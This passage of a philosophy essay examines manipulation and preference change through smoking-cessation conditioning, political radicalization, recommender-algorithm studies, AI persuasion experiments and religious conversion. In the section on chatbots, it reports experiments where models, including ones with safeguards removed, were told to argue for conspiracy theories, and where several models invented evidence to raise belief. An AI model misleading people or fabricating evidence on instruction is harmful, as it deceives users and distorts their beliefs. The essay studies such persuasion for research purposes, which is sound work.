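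The experiment is also a problem for Bovens's version of the disclosure test, which requires that a watchful person could in principle spot each instance of an influence. A sleeping person can't, and the method may depend on this, since it had no effect on people who were awake. Most people would still think it was enough that the volunteers agreed beforehand. Being able to spot each instance seems to matter mainly when a person hasn't given permission and has to protect herself.

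Frankfurt's critics would question giving Leila's permission so much weight. The philosopher Gary Watson objected that second-order desires are themselves only desires, so it isn't clear what gives them authority over the others. Fong and colleagues found that regret was more common among smokers who thought society disapproves of smoking. Leila's wish to be rid of the craving may therefore come partly from other people's disapproval, as Sam's wish to change may come partly from his church's. But regret was also more common among smokers who worried about their future health. Smoking is likely to damage Leila's health, which gives her a good reason to want to quit that doesn't depend on social pressure.

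### The same smells without asking

Now suppose that Hugo's wife, who is afraid for his lungs, conditions him in his sleep, although he has told her many times that he likes smoking and means to go on. She has acted without his approval, bypassed his reason and hidden what she was doing, and most people would say she manipulated him, even though her motive was kind.

The test of hypothetical disclosure is less clear about this, because it depends on whether the influence would still have worked if she had declared it. The smells might have worked just as well if she had told Hugo at bedtime, since the volunteers in the experiment knew they had signed up for a study, so she passes if only the smells' effect counts. But if she had told him, he would have slept in another room. The test therefore has to apply to her whole plan, which plainly would not have survived his knowing about it.

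Cellini and Parma point out that all the participants who cut down had wanted to quit, so nobody knows whether the method works on someone like Hugo. If it does, he may wake up disgusted by cigarettes and eventually be grateful. His gratitude would be at least partly self-confirming, like Elsa's. He might instead try to get his old pleasure back, as Frankfurt's willing addict would.

A stroke can change a smoker in much the same way. One of the patients with insula damage had smoked forty cigarettes a day and, according to Medical News Today, had felt no desire to quit. After the stroke, he said that his body "forgot the urge to smoke". He hadn't agreed to this, and his reason played no part in it, but he wasn't manipulated, because no one gave him the stroke. A process can bypass reason completely without being manipulation, so the process test can identify manipulation only when someone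 exerted the influence.

Leila's case is harder to judge. Suppose her husband conditions her secretly, knowing that she wants to quit but has never asked for help. Her wish to quit is weak evidence that she would have agreed to this, though he could say that she would have. In a study by Giné and colleagues, a bank offered smokers a contract. About 73 percent of them wanted to stop at some point in their lives, but only 18 percent wanted to stop now and 11 percent signed. Leila may also have a meta-preference about the means. She might want to beat the craving herself, or hate the thought of anyone tampering with her while she sleeps.

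What someone would have agreed to can matter when nobody can ask them, as when doctors treat an unconscious patient, but Leila's husband could have asked her. He wronged her less than Hugo's wife wronged Hugo, because Leila wanted the change, but he still manipulated her.

### Could smoking be a considered choice?

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy raised an objection to treating smokers as people in the grip of a desire they reject. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), they argued that an addict can be carrying out a consistent plan. In a simplified form of their model, a smoker chooses how much to smoke in each period so as to maximize

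$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\beta^{t}\,u(c_t,S_t,y_t),\qquad S_{t+1}=(1-\delta)S_t+c_t.$$

Here $c_t$ is how much she smokes in period $t$, $y_t$ is everything else she consumes, and $u$ is the satisfaction she gets. The stock $S_t$ represents her past smoking, and a share $\delta$ of it wears off each period. The factor $\beta$, which is less than one, measures how much she cares about the future. A larger stock makes her worse off but makes the next cigarette more valuable to her, which is how the model represents addiction. In the model, she knows this when she chooses how much to smoke. If she cares little enough about the distant future, or if quitting would be painful enough, her best plan may be to go on smoking.

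On this view, Leila's complaints don't show that she disowns her desire to smoke. She may only wish that cigarettes were harmless, as most people wish that good things were free. If so, it would be a mistake to treat her craving as not really hers, or to adopt a policy meant to rescue her from it.

Fong and colleagues reply that the widespread regret they found makes it doubtful that people serve their own interests by starting and continuing to smoke. Regret alone doesn't refute the theory, because someone can make a sensible bet, lose it and wish she hadn't made it. A survey of current smokers also leaves out everyone who has already quit, so it probably overstates how often the bet goes wrong. Even so, 90 percent is a high rate of regret for a bet that people supposedly understood. Most of the smokers in Nayak and colleagues' survey said they had started without much thought, and over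 half said they hadn't considered how long they would smoke. They were recalling events from long ago, but their answers don't suggest that they had planned to smoke for life.

This evidence is more about why people start smoking than why they continue, but the deposit contracts provide evidence about continuing. The smoker in Becker and Murphy's model discounts the future at a constant rate, so she expects to carry out tomorrow the plan she makes today. As Giné and colleagues note, a smoker in a model like this has no reason to pay to restrict her later choices. A smoker who expects to give in to cravings despite her resolution does have a reason, and 83 people locked up their own money without interest. Some may have had other motives. One man first signed up to save for medicine for his wife, who had cancer. But smokers who already tried to avoid places that made them want to smoke were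 more likely to sign, which suggests that many knew they had a problem with self-control.

The contracts are evidence against the theory only in the case of the people who signed them. The other 89 percent may have included contented smokers like Hugo, people who overestimated their willpower, and people who didn't trust the bank. Of those who declined, 72 percent had told the marketers they wanted to stop smoking at some point. Becker and Murphy could answer that a rational planner may intend to quit later, and a survey answer can't distinguish her from someone who has been putting off quitting for twenty years.

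## Political radicalization: a change its subject later defends

Political radicalization moves someone to views far from those of most people around them, and often gets them to care about things they didn't care about before. People who join a radical political movement usually defend the change sincerely and tend to say that it opened their eyes, whereas most smokers wish they had never started. Anyone applying the endorsement test has to decide how much weight to give that defence.

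### From a grievance to a cause

Connor is twenty-four and loads lorries at a depot in a small town. The depot closes, and the firm that takes over its contracts hires mostly immigrants, at lower pay. At this point his grievance is reasonable. A former workmate adds him to the group chat of a movement called the League, which says it stands for the town's own people. Its members lend him money, drive him to job interviews and take him to the pub on Fridays. They also tell him that councillors took bribes to let the depot close. A year later he gives the League most of his free time and no longer speaks to Marek, a Polish man he worked beside for four years. He says he sees things more clearly than he ever has.

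Connor has changed in two ways. He now believes that councillors took bribes, a factual claim that a good audit could refute. He has also stopped caring what happens to Marek, and the audit might not reverse that. The belief made it easier to stop caring, and having stopped makes him less inclined to check the belief. Only the loss of concern is strictly a preference change, but much of the research relevant to radicalization measures beliefs.

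He hasn't hurt anyone, either. Holding radical views is different from committing political violence, and people with the same goal often disagree about using force. William Lloyd Garrison demanded the immediate end of American slavery and rejected all violence, while John Brown led an armed raid for the same cause in 1859. In *The Vices and Virtues of Extremism*, the philosopher Quassim Cassam (2021) develops the idea of an extremist mindset, which draws attention to how a person thinks as well as what he wants or does.

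Berger (2024), in *The Social Construction of Extremism*, finds no agreed definition of extremism and notes that most definitions place it at the fringe of a society, relative to the mainstream. By that standard, an opponent of slavery in 1780 was an extremist, and a movement stops being extreme once it takes power. Calling Connor radicalized therefore describes how far his views have moved from his neighbours', but not how the League changed them.

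### Why his approval can't clear the League

Suppose an observer suspects that the League manipulated Connor, and then hears that he is glad he joined. Let $M$ stand for manipulation and $A$ for his later approval. By Bayes' rule, the odds of manipulation after hearing of his approval are

$$\frac{P(M\mid A)}{P(\neg M\mid A)}=\frac{P(M)}{P(\neg M)}\times\frac{P(A\mid M)}{P(A\mid \neg M)}.$$

The last fraction compares how often people approve after successful manipulation with how often they approve after an honest change of mind. If 95 in 100 approve in both cases, the fraction is one, so the observer should be exactly as suspicious as before.

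It is probably close to one, because Connor's approval is self-confirming, like Elsa's. He now thinks the town's own people come first, and he would be glad to have learned this whether it came from sound arguments, forged documents or loneliness.

Asking about the means instead of the result could help with Elsa once she was out of her cult, but it may not help with Connor, because a movement can also change what its recruits think about means. If Connor has come to see the town as under attack, he may think a few lies were justified to wake people up. His meta-preferences would then come from the same source as his preferences, so they would no longer be an independent check.

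Recruits who felt cheated have mostly left, so nearly everyone surveyed at the Friday pub would be grateful, no matter how the League had treated its recruits.

### The people this would discredit

Connor's gratitude is no evidence either way about whether he was manipulated. A manipulated man would say just the same, so the fraction in the formula is one. Treating gratitude like his as a sign of manipulation would discredit some of the people whose changes of mind we most admire.

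In 1785 Thomas Clarkson, a student at Cambridge, entered a Latin essay competition on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. By his own account, he wanted the prize. His reading, which included a book by the Quaker Anthony Benezet, horrified him. He won, and on the road to London he got off his horse and concluded that if his essay was true, somebody should put a stop to slavery, and he spent much of the next sixty years trying to end it. Lady Constance Lytton met suffragettes on a seaside holiday in 1908 and disapproved of their militant methods. She was soon going to prison with them, and she wrote a book defending what she had done.

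Clarkson was converted mostly by reading, while Lytton's conversion looks more like Connor's, with new friends first and full commitment later. Clarkson and Lytton both approved of their conversions by the standards they had gained from them. If that made their approval worthless and the change suspect, nobody could legitimately acquire a new value and be glad of it. The same rule would make it suspect to talk Connor out of the League later, because he would probably be grateful for that too.

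Approval carries some information when it could easily have gone the other way. Lytton kept living among relatives who disliked what she was doing, so she regularly heard the case against it and had somewhere to go if she changed her mind. Connor sees almost nobody outside the League. If he moved away for a year, made other friends and still thought the League had been right about the town, his approval would carry more information, though it would not show that the League was right.

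A person's new values can also give him reason to object to how he acquired them. Suppose the League has taught Connor to despise liars, and he finds out that its organizers forged the council minutes that first convinced him. By the League's own standards, he now has a reason to be angry. So instead of asking whether he is glad he changed, it is better to ask whether he still approves of the change once he knows each step that led to it. This question can detect some manipulation, but not by a movement that has taught its members to excuse forgery.

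### Reasoning well from a filtered supply

Nobody forged anything in the League's group chat, which makes Connor's case harder for the process test. Suppose the town has a hundred burglaries a year, and immigrants, who make up a tenth of its population, commit ten of them. Connor wonders whether immigrants commit a tenth of the burglaries or half. The chat accurately reports the ten burglaries by immigrants and leaves out the other ninety.

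If each post described a burglary picked at random, a post about an immigrant burglar would be five times as likely if immigrants committed half of all burglaries as if they committed a tenth. Ten such posts in a row would favour the "half" theory by $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million to one. Even if Connor started out believing the odds against that theory were a million to one, he should end up believing they are nearly ten to one in its favour.

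His arithmetic is right and every post is true. His one mistake is treating the posts as a random sample. A chat that reports only burglaries by immigrants would show him an unbroken run of them whichever theory was true, so the run is almost no evidence for either.

The political scientist Russell Hardin (2014) named this condition in *The Crippled Epistemology of Extremism*, an essay first published in 2002. According to Bend Bulletin's *Politics' 'crippled epistemology'* (2012), he argued that many extremists, though not stupid, mad or badly educated, draw on very few sources, all on their own side, and that many listen only to one another. Connor could correct for the filter if he trusted a source outside it. But the League has told him that the local newspaper depends on council advertising, and if he believes this, a report that clears the councillors will look like more of the cover-up.

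There is disagreement about how much Connor is to blame. In *Hostile Epistemology*, Nguyen describes an approach, which he links to Cassam, that attributes much of the misinformation crisis to people's bad intellectual character. The philosopher Neil Levy holds nearly the opposite view, that people form bad beliefs by responding rationally to the evidence in front of them. The psychologist David Dunning adds that people often can't tell when they lack expertise, so a conscientious person may not realize that anything is missing. Levy seems to be right about the burglary example, although a more curious man might have asked who chose the posts.

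If Levy is right about many recruits, a process test that checks only for bypassed reason will pass them. The test must also check how the evidence reached the person. But everyone's evidence is filtered, sometimes more heavily for people who accept the prevailing view than for radicals. In 1835 a mob in Charleston, South Carolina, burned abolitionist pamphlets taken from the post office. A planter's son who grew up there could have reasoned flawlessly from what he was allowed to read and concluded that slavery was benign. Clarkson, who had lived among people who took the slave trade for granted, had probably heard more of both sides.

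The abolitionists selected their evidence too. They chose their best-known print, which showed more than 450 captives packed in rows on the slave ship *Brookes*, because it was shocking. But it showed only as many people as a new law allowed, and the ship had carried over 600. A reader who learned how the campaigners chose the print would have had little reason to think better of the trade. But if Connor learned how the League picks its posts, he would have to discard all ten.

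This is a use of hypothetical disclosure, which works better here than actual disclosure. Openly ideological movements often pass the test of actual disclosure, unlike a cult that hides its name from newcomers. The suffragettes sold a newspaper called *Votes for Women*, and the League prints its aims on its leaflets. Connor always knew that the League's members wanted to convert him, but they never told him about the filter. The ten posts would have lost most of their force under the heading "We report only burglaries by immigrants".

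### Recommenders and the missing starting point

Many people suspect that recommendation software does to its users what the League's chat did to Connor. Researchers have tested this on real platforms, and in each test they had to decide what a user would have watched or thought without the recommendations.

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, tracked 1,181 Americans on YouTube between July and December 2020. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded the videos they watched and the ones YouTube recommended. The researchers used experts' lists to identify extremist channels and a milder group they called alternative, which presents discredited views as unfairly marginalized. Only 15 percent of participants watched anything from an alternative channel and 6 percent anything from an extremist one. Just 0.6 percent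 of participants accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist channels. Viewers tended to have scored high on hostility to women in a survey two years before.

They also defined the "rabbit hole" strictly. A participant had to follow a recommendation from a less extreme type of channel to an alternative or extremist video, while not subscribed to the video's channel or any other of its type. This happened in 0.01 percent of video visits and to 3 percent of participants. For extremist videos alone, it happened to 1 percent of participants.

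These figures are good evidence that YouTube was seldom leading newcomers to extremist channels in late 2020. They are weaker evidence about how the existing audience got there. Someone who subscribed to such a channel in 2017 because YouTube recommended it would appear in the data as a person who seeks it out. Chen and colleagues raise this possibility, since YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 and susceptible users may have become radical before that. A 2020 baseline counts the effects of whatever happened earlier as the user's own taste, and Leila's baseline had the same problem.

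In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the recommender's effect from users' own choices. They took the viewing histories of 125 real users, most of them consumers of far-right videos, and had four automated accounts watch the same 60 videos from each history. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the user's history. Of the other three, one clicked on YouTube's top recommendation, one on a random recommendation from the sidebar and one on a random recommendation from the homepage. These three accounts watched videos that were less partisan than those the real user had watched, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. When an account switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar after about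 30 videos, though a few remained on the homepage.

The researchers define a user's preference as

$$\hat{y}^{\text{pref}}=y^{\text{expr}}-y^{\text{alg}},$$

where $y^{\text{expr}}$ is how partisan the videos were that the user actually watched and $y^{\text{alg}}$ is how partisan the videos were that the recommender would have led to. They conclude that what people watch mostly reflects what they want. But the real user had made those choices on YouTube, with recommendations on the screen and perhaps after years of following them. Anything the recommender had already done to his taste is in $y^{\text{expr}}$, and the subtraction assigns it to him.

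The result also poses a difficulty for the natural-trajectory test. If the heavy far-right viewer's own path is the baseline, then under the test a recommender that draws him toward moderate videos is as suspect as one that draws a moderate viewer to the far right.

The third study measured opinions as well as viewing. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with American users of X in the summer of 2023. At the time, users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one that showed only posts from accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

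Among those who had been on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinion to the right:

- The score for sharing Republican policy priorities, such as immigration and crime, rose from 38 to 43 percent.
- The share who found the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable rose from 20 to 25 percent.
- The share with a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose from 33 to 41 percent.

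An index of all the policy and news questions moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Party loyalty and dislike of the other party did not change detectably, so the experiment did not produce a change like Connor's. The answers about priorities come closer to measuring what people want than most research in this area does.

Switching the algorithm off for seven weeks had no significant effect on any of these attitudes among people who had been using it. The researchers think this is because participants newly exposed to the algorithm started following conservative activists, and people still see posts from accounts they follow on a chronological feed. That would make the original shift hard to undo. However, no participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The people who lost it were long-standing users, and nobody had measured their opinions before they first used it. People who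 had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from the rest in ways the researchers could not observe. The study therefore doesn't directly show that the algorithm had produced its regular users' views.

If the researchers' explanation is right, any baseline that starts today has a problem, including one based on Carroll and colleagues' inaction policy. If the system stopped acting now, a regular user of X would still have a list of accounts that it helped to choose. The user's opinions would be much the same whether the system stopped or continued, so comparing the two would make it look harmless. A baseline has to start before the first exposure, and an experimenter can arrange that only for newcomers. Parents, newspapers and other platforms have already shaped even newcomers' views. A baseline can therefore usefully show what a particular influence has added since a particular date,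 but it can't show what a person's politics would be if they were wholly his own.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Software can also weaken conspiracy beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people who believed in a conspiracy theory described it to a chatbot in their own words, along with the evidence that convinced them. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 Turbo, answered that evidence point by point. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, the experiments included 2,190 believers, whose confidence in their theory fell by about 20 percent on average and was still down two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the chatbot claims they examined as true and none as false.

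Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) later tried the method on theories that were only days old. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, they recruited people who suspected a conspiracy behind the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A conversation with the chatbot lowered belief by about seven points out of 100, compared with an unrelated chat. Because so little was known about Trump's attacker, the chatbot relied less on facts than usual and more on urging caution and asking people what would change their minds.

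In the Kirk experiment, talking to the debunking chatbot had no effect on support for political violence, which averaged about 12 out of 100 with or without the conversation and so had little room to fall. Still, people can believe a conspiracy theory without wanting anyone hurt, and giving it up may not change their views on violence. None of these experiments measured whether people's values had changed.

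The same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against it. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, and the table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

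| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two rows, the difference in size between the two directions could be due to chance. But arguing against the theory produced more very large shifts. With the safeguards removed, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points away from the theory, while 7 percent moved that far toward it. Nobody knows how long the new conspiracy beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers immediately told participants that the chatbot had misled them and had it rebut its own false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell to about six points below where it had started.

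The fourth experiment used four newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied, and raised belief in the conspiracy theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and people who talked to it believed the theory less afterward. Whether a chatbot will promote a conspiracy theory therefore depends a good deal on how its developers built it.

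These participants' experience was very different from Connor's year with the League. They were undecided, had a single conversation, and didn't join anything afterwards. They also became only slightly more willing, if at all, to post in favour of the theory, whereas those who had heard the case against it became much more willing to post against it.

### Telling people that a machine wrote it

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether people are less persuaded by a message when they are told an AI wrote it. Each of 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy that few people have strong views about, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. Support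 for the policy rose by an average of 9.7 points. The AI label made no significant difference, even though nearly everyone who saw it believed it.

The experiment can't rule out a small effect. Compared with the human label, the AI label might have made the message almost three points less persuasive or nearly one point more persuasive. Other researchers have found a larger penalty. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI, and others in which the label hardly mattered. In conversations about conspiracy theories, at least, the label seems to matter little. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, Boissin, Costello and Alonso presented the same kind of chatbot as either an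 AI tool or a human expert, and found no significant difference in how far belief fell.

AI persuasion still works when people know that an AI wrote the message, but this is weak evidence that it passes the test of hypothetical disclosure, because the label leaves out the aim and the method. A reader still doesn't know whether someone told the AI to mislead him, or which facts it left out. A label saying "This chatbot has instructions to convince you, and may make things up" would be a more serious test, but none of these experiments used one before the conversation.

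### Can the tests tell the two directions apart?

Most people would say that the chatbot arguing for a false conspiracy theory manipulates its users and that the one arguing against it doesn't, or is at least much less objectionable. It would be convenient if one of the four tests could explain this without anyone first having to decide which side is right. A test that depended on that decision would be open to abuse, because a government could label any dissent it disliked as manipulation. But a test that ignores content may not distinguish the two chatbots.

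The natural-trajectory test can't distinguish manipulation from acceptable preference change here, because shifts of 13.6 points in one direction and 12.1 in the other are departures of about the same size from the same starting point. The problem extends beyond this experiment, since a formal model of preferences can describe a conspiracy feed and a personal trainer with the same mathematics.

The endorsement test does no better. All the participants were unsure beforehand, so neither side had their prior approval. The researchers asked participants what they thought of the chatbot, but not whether they approved of having changed their minds. In the first two experiments, participants found the chatbot arguing for the conspiracy theory more informative and less adversarial than the one arguing against it. When the researchers pooled all four experiments and kept only the conversations in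 which the chatbot had followed its instructions, the ratings favoured the chatbot arguing against the theory, so the ratings weren't a reliable way to identify the misleading conversations.

The two kinds of influence do seem to respond differently to disclosure. The corrections eliminated the belief that the misleading chatbots had created, but in the fourth experiment they left the effect of arguing against the theories intact. However, this difference comes from judging whether the chatbots' claims were true. The correction consisted largely of pointing out which claims were false, and a fact-checker who got the facts backwards would have produced the opposite result.

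The process test comes closest. One version depends on whether the influencer was sincere, which an outsider can sometimes establish without knowing who is right. By that version, a chatbot that follows an instruction to lie is manipulative, but the workmate who recruited Connor is not, because he believed everything he said. The debunkers' chatbot may also be a manipulator by Gorin's standard, because it too was assigned its conclusion in advance and would presumably have argued just as readily against a true conspiracy theory.

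Another version requires accuracy from both sides. In the third experiment, the researchers told both chatbots to use only accurate claims. This instruction was neutral between the two conclusions, but it cut the effect of arguing for the theories by nearly two-thirds and barely changed the effect of arguing against them. In about 15 percent of the conversations in which the chatbot was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. So a rule about how to argue can separate the two directions without anyone declaring in advance which conclusion is correct. Someone still has to check the individual claims, but people can more easily agree on whether a document exists than on whether there is a plot.

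Even so, the accurate chatbot raised belief in the theories by nearly five points, partly by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, much as the League does with burglaries. A rule against false claims therefore needs a second rule about selection, such as asking whether the argument would still be convincing if the listener knew what the speaker had left out. Applying that second rule requires knowing which omitted facts matter, and people who disagree about the conclusion will often disagree about that too.

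Checking claims helps least when radicalization changes a person's values. Suppose every fact the League gives Connor is true and in proportion, and he still decides that Marek's interests don't count. Clarkson's reading led him to care about more people, while the League has led Connor to care about fewer. Most of us think the first change is an improvement and the second a loss, but that is a judgment about what they came to value. We can't reach it with any version of the four tests, because all four concern how people change.

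## Religious conversion: open invitation, concealed recruitment and deprogramming

It is hard to judge how Connor changed without also judging what he came to value. Religious conversion makes this easier, because people reach the same faith by very different routes. Suppose four people now belong to one church, say the same prayers, and give it a tenth of what they earn:

- Tomas had no religion until the week after his father's funeral, when he was walking alone on a beach and felt for about ten minutes that someone was with him. The next Sunday he went into the nearest church.
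- Priya's friend Anna told her that she belonged to the church and would love Priya to try it. Priya went, asked a lot of questions, and joined after a year.
- Ben signed up for what he thought was a weekend of volunteering. The organizers told him they had no connection with any religion. He stayed on, and learned three weeks later that they all belonged to the church.
- Esther's parents took her to services from infancy. She said the prayers for twenty years without thinking about them, and some time in her thirties she noticed that she meant them.

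If something went wrong in Ben's conversion and not in the others, the faith itself can't explain the difference, since all four share it. The natural-trajectory test can't explain it either, because Tomas, Priya and Ben all ended up far from where they were heading. Esther didn't, but only if her baseline includes her parents, and Nell's case showed how little it means to call one upbringing the natural one. The test is also hard to apply to Tomas, because he would say God influenced him, while an atheist would say it was grief.

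### Choosing a faith before knowing it

If L. A. Paul is right about transformative experience, none of the four could have fully approved of the change in advance. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what something is like and nothing else could have taught them that, as when they first taste a durian. She calls an experience personally transformative if it changes what someone cares about most. Paul imagines someone who could become a vampire. His friends have all become vampires and say it is wonderful, but they are judging as vampires, and he still can't tell what it would be like for him.

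Religious conversion can be transformative in both ways, which causes trouble for the usual method of making a choice. That method is to work out the expected value of each option $a$,

$$EV(a)=\sum_i p_i\,v(o_i),$$

where each $o_i$ is a possible outcome, $p_i$ is its probability, and $v(o_i)$ is how much the person values it. Priya can guess at the probabilities. But Paul argues that she can't fill in the value of a life of faith, because she doesn't know what it is like, and that joining may replace $v$ with a different set of values. Suppose Priya now rates a religious life at 2 out of 10 and a secular life at 6, and that after joining she would rate them at 9 and 3. By her present ratings she should stay away, and by her later ratings she should join.

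The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes giving some weight to both present and later ratings. On these numbers, joining is the better choice unless Priya's present ratings get at least 60 percent of the weight. This gives her a way to choose, provided that she can estimate her later ratings, but it doesn't protect her from manipulation. The method would make a strong case for joining Elsa's cult, because the better a group is at making recruits love it, the higher their later ratings will be.

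In *Big Decisions: Opting, Converting, Drifting* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit describes a similar gap between an Old Person and a New Person, each of whom may be consistent. Someone who opts knows she is making an irrevocable choice that will change her deeply, and she remains aware of the life she could have had instead. Someone who converts changes abruptly and no longer sees the alternative as a real option. Someone who drifts takes small steps and realizes only in retrospect that they amounted to a decision.

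Priya comes closest to opting, though she can leave the church. Tomas converted in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, and Esther drifted. Ben also drifted, agreeing to stay another day and then another week. Each step may have felt as small to him as Esther's did to her, but his drifting was quite different because the organizers had planned where his steps would lead.

Agnes Callard replies to Paul and Ullmann-Margalit in *Aspiration* (2018) that focusing on the moment of decision makes such changes look like leaps, when people often work their way into a new value over months or years. At her first service, Priya suspected that there was more to the hymns than she could hear. This partial grasp gave her a reason to come back, as Daniel's did with jazz, and the reason improved as she understood more. She didn't need to know in advance what a life of faith is like, as long as she was willing to learn.

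Callard's account fits Priya, and probably Esther's later years. It doesn't fit what happened to Tomas on the beach, because he wasn't trying to learn anything there, but it may describe what he did afterwards. Ben could not aspire to a faith that nobody had mentioned to him. He may have aspired to be more useful to other people, and the organizers used that wish for their own purpose.

If Callard is right, prior endorsement can mean approving of an attempt to find out what life in the church is like, rather than approving of the result. That attempt requires a fair sample of church life, which a Sunday service provides but a volunteering weekend with the religion taken out does not.

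### How many guests stayed

Much of the evidence about high-pressure recruitment comes from the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in Seoul in 1954 and whose members regard him as the Messiah. In *The Unification Church*, the sociologist Eileen Barker (2018) doubts that it ever had more than a few thousand members in the West during the late 1970s and 1980s. These members were mostly young, middle-class and well educated. They spent long hours raising money on the street and married people they had met only hours before. Many parents concluded that the church had brainwashed their children, meaning that it had used a method the children could neither resist nor recover from.

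Barker tested this by following more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011), she reports that 90 percent of them did not join, and that most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. A review of her book in The Spectator (1984) puts the share who were full-time members two years later at 4 percent.

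The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found much the same in the United States. For *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), he studied people attending a 21-day sequence of workshops. After the first two days 71 percent dropped out, and 9 percent eventually joined. Those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the church than those who dropped out late.

A method that fails nine times in ten isn't irresistible, and if most converts later leave, its effects aren't irreversible. So the figures refute the claim that frightened the parents. But the church may still have manipulated the people it did convert. A swindler whose letters fool one person in a hundred has still deceived that person. Critics of the movement thought 4 percent was high. They pointed out that only about 1 percent of the audience at Billy Graham's evangelical rallies came forward at the end, and that those people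 then went home to their families and jobs. The comparison is loose, though, because anyone who agrees to a residential workshop is already more interested than most people in a stadium.

For the process test, the figures mainly show that guests could stop, and they show less about what moved those who stayed. Members never left a guest alone and showered everyone with praise. The Spectator quotes Barker as saying that someone in Liverpool told her she had a beautiful nose, and that in San Francisco she received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend". But she also thinks the church's religious teaching attracted many converts and that outsiders have often overlooked this. Someone who joined because the teaching persuaded him would do better on the process test than someone who joined because nobody had ever been so nice to him, but the two would look the same in the retention figures.

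Priya passes the process test easily, and so does Esther if she could have stopped going once she was grown up. Tomas's case is less clear. His ten minutes on the beach bypassed his reasoning about as completely as the stroke that ended a smoker's craving, but he had plenty of time afterwards to decide what to make of the experience. William James argued in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902) that people should judge such experiences by their fruits, not their roots. That seems fair to Tomas, since nobody arranged his experience. But applying that standard to Ben would excuse the organizers as long as he turned out well.

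### Judgments that depend on how a person left

All four converts are glad they belong to the church, so later endorsement doesn't distinguish them. People who have left a movement no longer share its values, which might make them better judges. The sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had chosen to leave the Unification Church, the Hare Krishna movement or the Children of God. When he asked how they now felt about their time there, 67 percent said they were wiser for it and only 9 percent felt that the group had duped or brainwashed them. A *Book Review* (1991) of his *Leaving Cults* quotes him on the "almost complete absence of brainwashing accusations". Wright found some of his subjects through posters and newspaper advertisements, so they may not be typical.

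Some parents hired deprogrammers, sometimes for tens of thousands of dollars, to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they gave up the faith. In 1981 Trudy Solomon published a survey of former Unification Church members, many of whom had been through deprogramming or the counselling that often followed it. Those who had more contact with the anti-cult movement relied more on brainwashing to explain why they had joined. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, cites several other studies in which people who left by themselves condemned their former movements much less than deprogrammed members did.

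One explanation is that deprogrammers taught their captives that they had been brainwashed. But members weren't randomly assigned to leave on their own or be deprogrammed, so other explanations are possible. Parents may have been quicker to hire a deprogrammer when a movement had treated their child badly or had a strong hold on them. Each group also has a motive for its answer. People who left on their own can easily believe that they were always free to go. Those who were removed by force may find it comforting to think that no one could have resisted.

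Other people's expectations may also affect how former members remember their conversions. Barker describes a meeting of a British anti-cult group at which four former members of religious movements said that the ideas and the enthusiasm had attracted them, and that they had later become disillusioned or wanted to move on. Relatives in the audience kept pressing them to say how the movements had brainwashed them, and eventually a woman stood up and shouted that they didn't want to hear this. A former member who depended on such an audience for friends and support would have had a strong incentive to remember his conversion differently.

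Deprogramming also tries to change what someone values, and it does badly on the tests overall. It passes the test of actual disclosure because its aim is open, but the convert hasn't agreed to it and can't leave until he gives the right answer. Many people were grateful afterwards, but so were members of the church, and in both cases the endorsement is self-confirming. If gratitude justified deprogramming, it would also justify what the church did.

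Defenders could say that deprogramming restores a capacity the church has destroyed, much as feeding restores the judgment of a starving patient. But with anorexia there is evidence of impairment apart from the patient's refusal. For converts that evidence was thin, and most would have left without help. According to Barker, some went back to their movement after a deprogramming, more fanatical than before and no longer trusting their parents. In *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977), a California appeals court refused to let parents take legal custody of their adult children for deprogramming, because doing so meant judging whether the children's faith was true. Like Anna, the parents could have told their children plainly what worried them and let them walk away.

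### A dinner invitation in San Francisco

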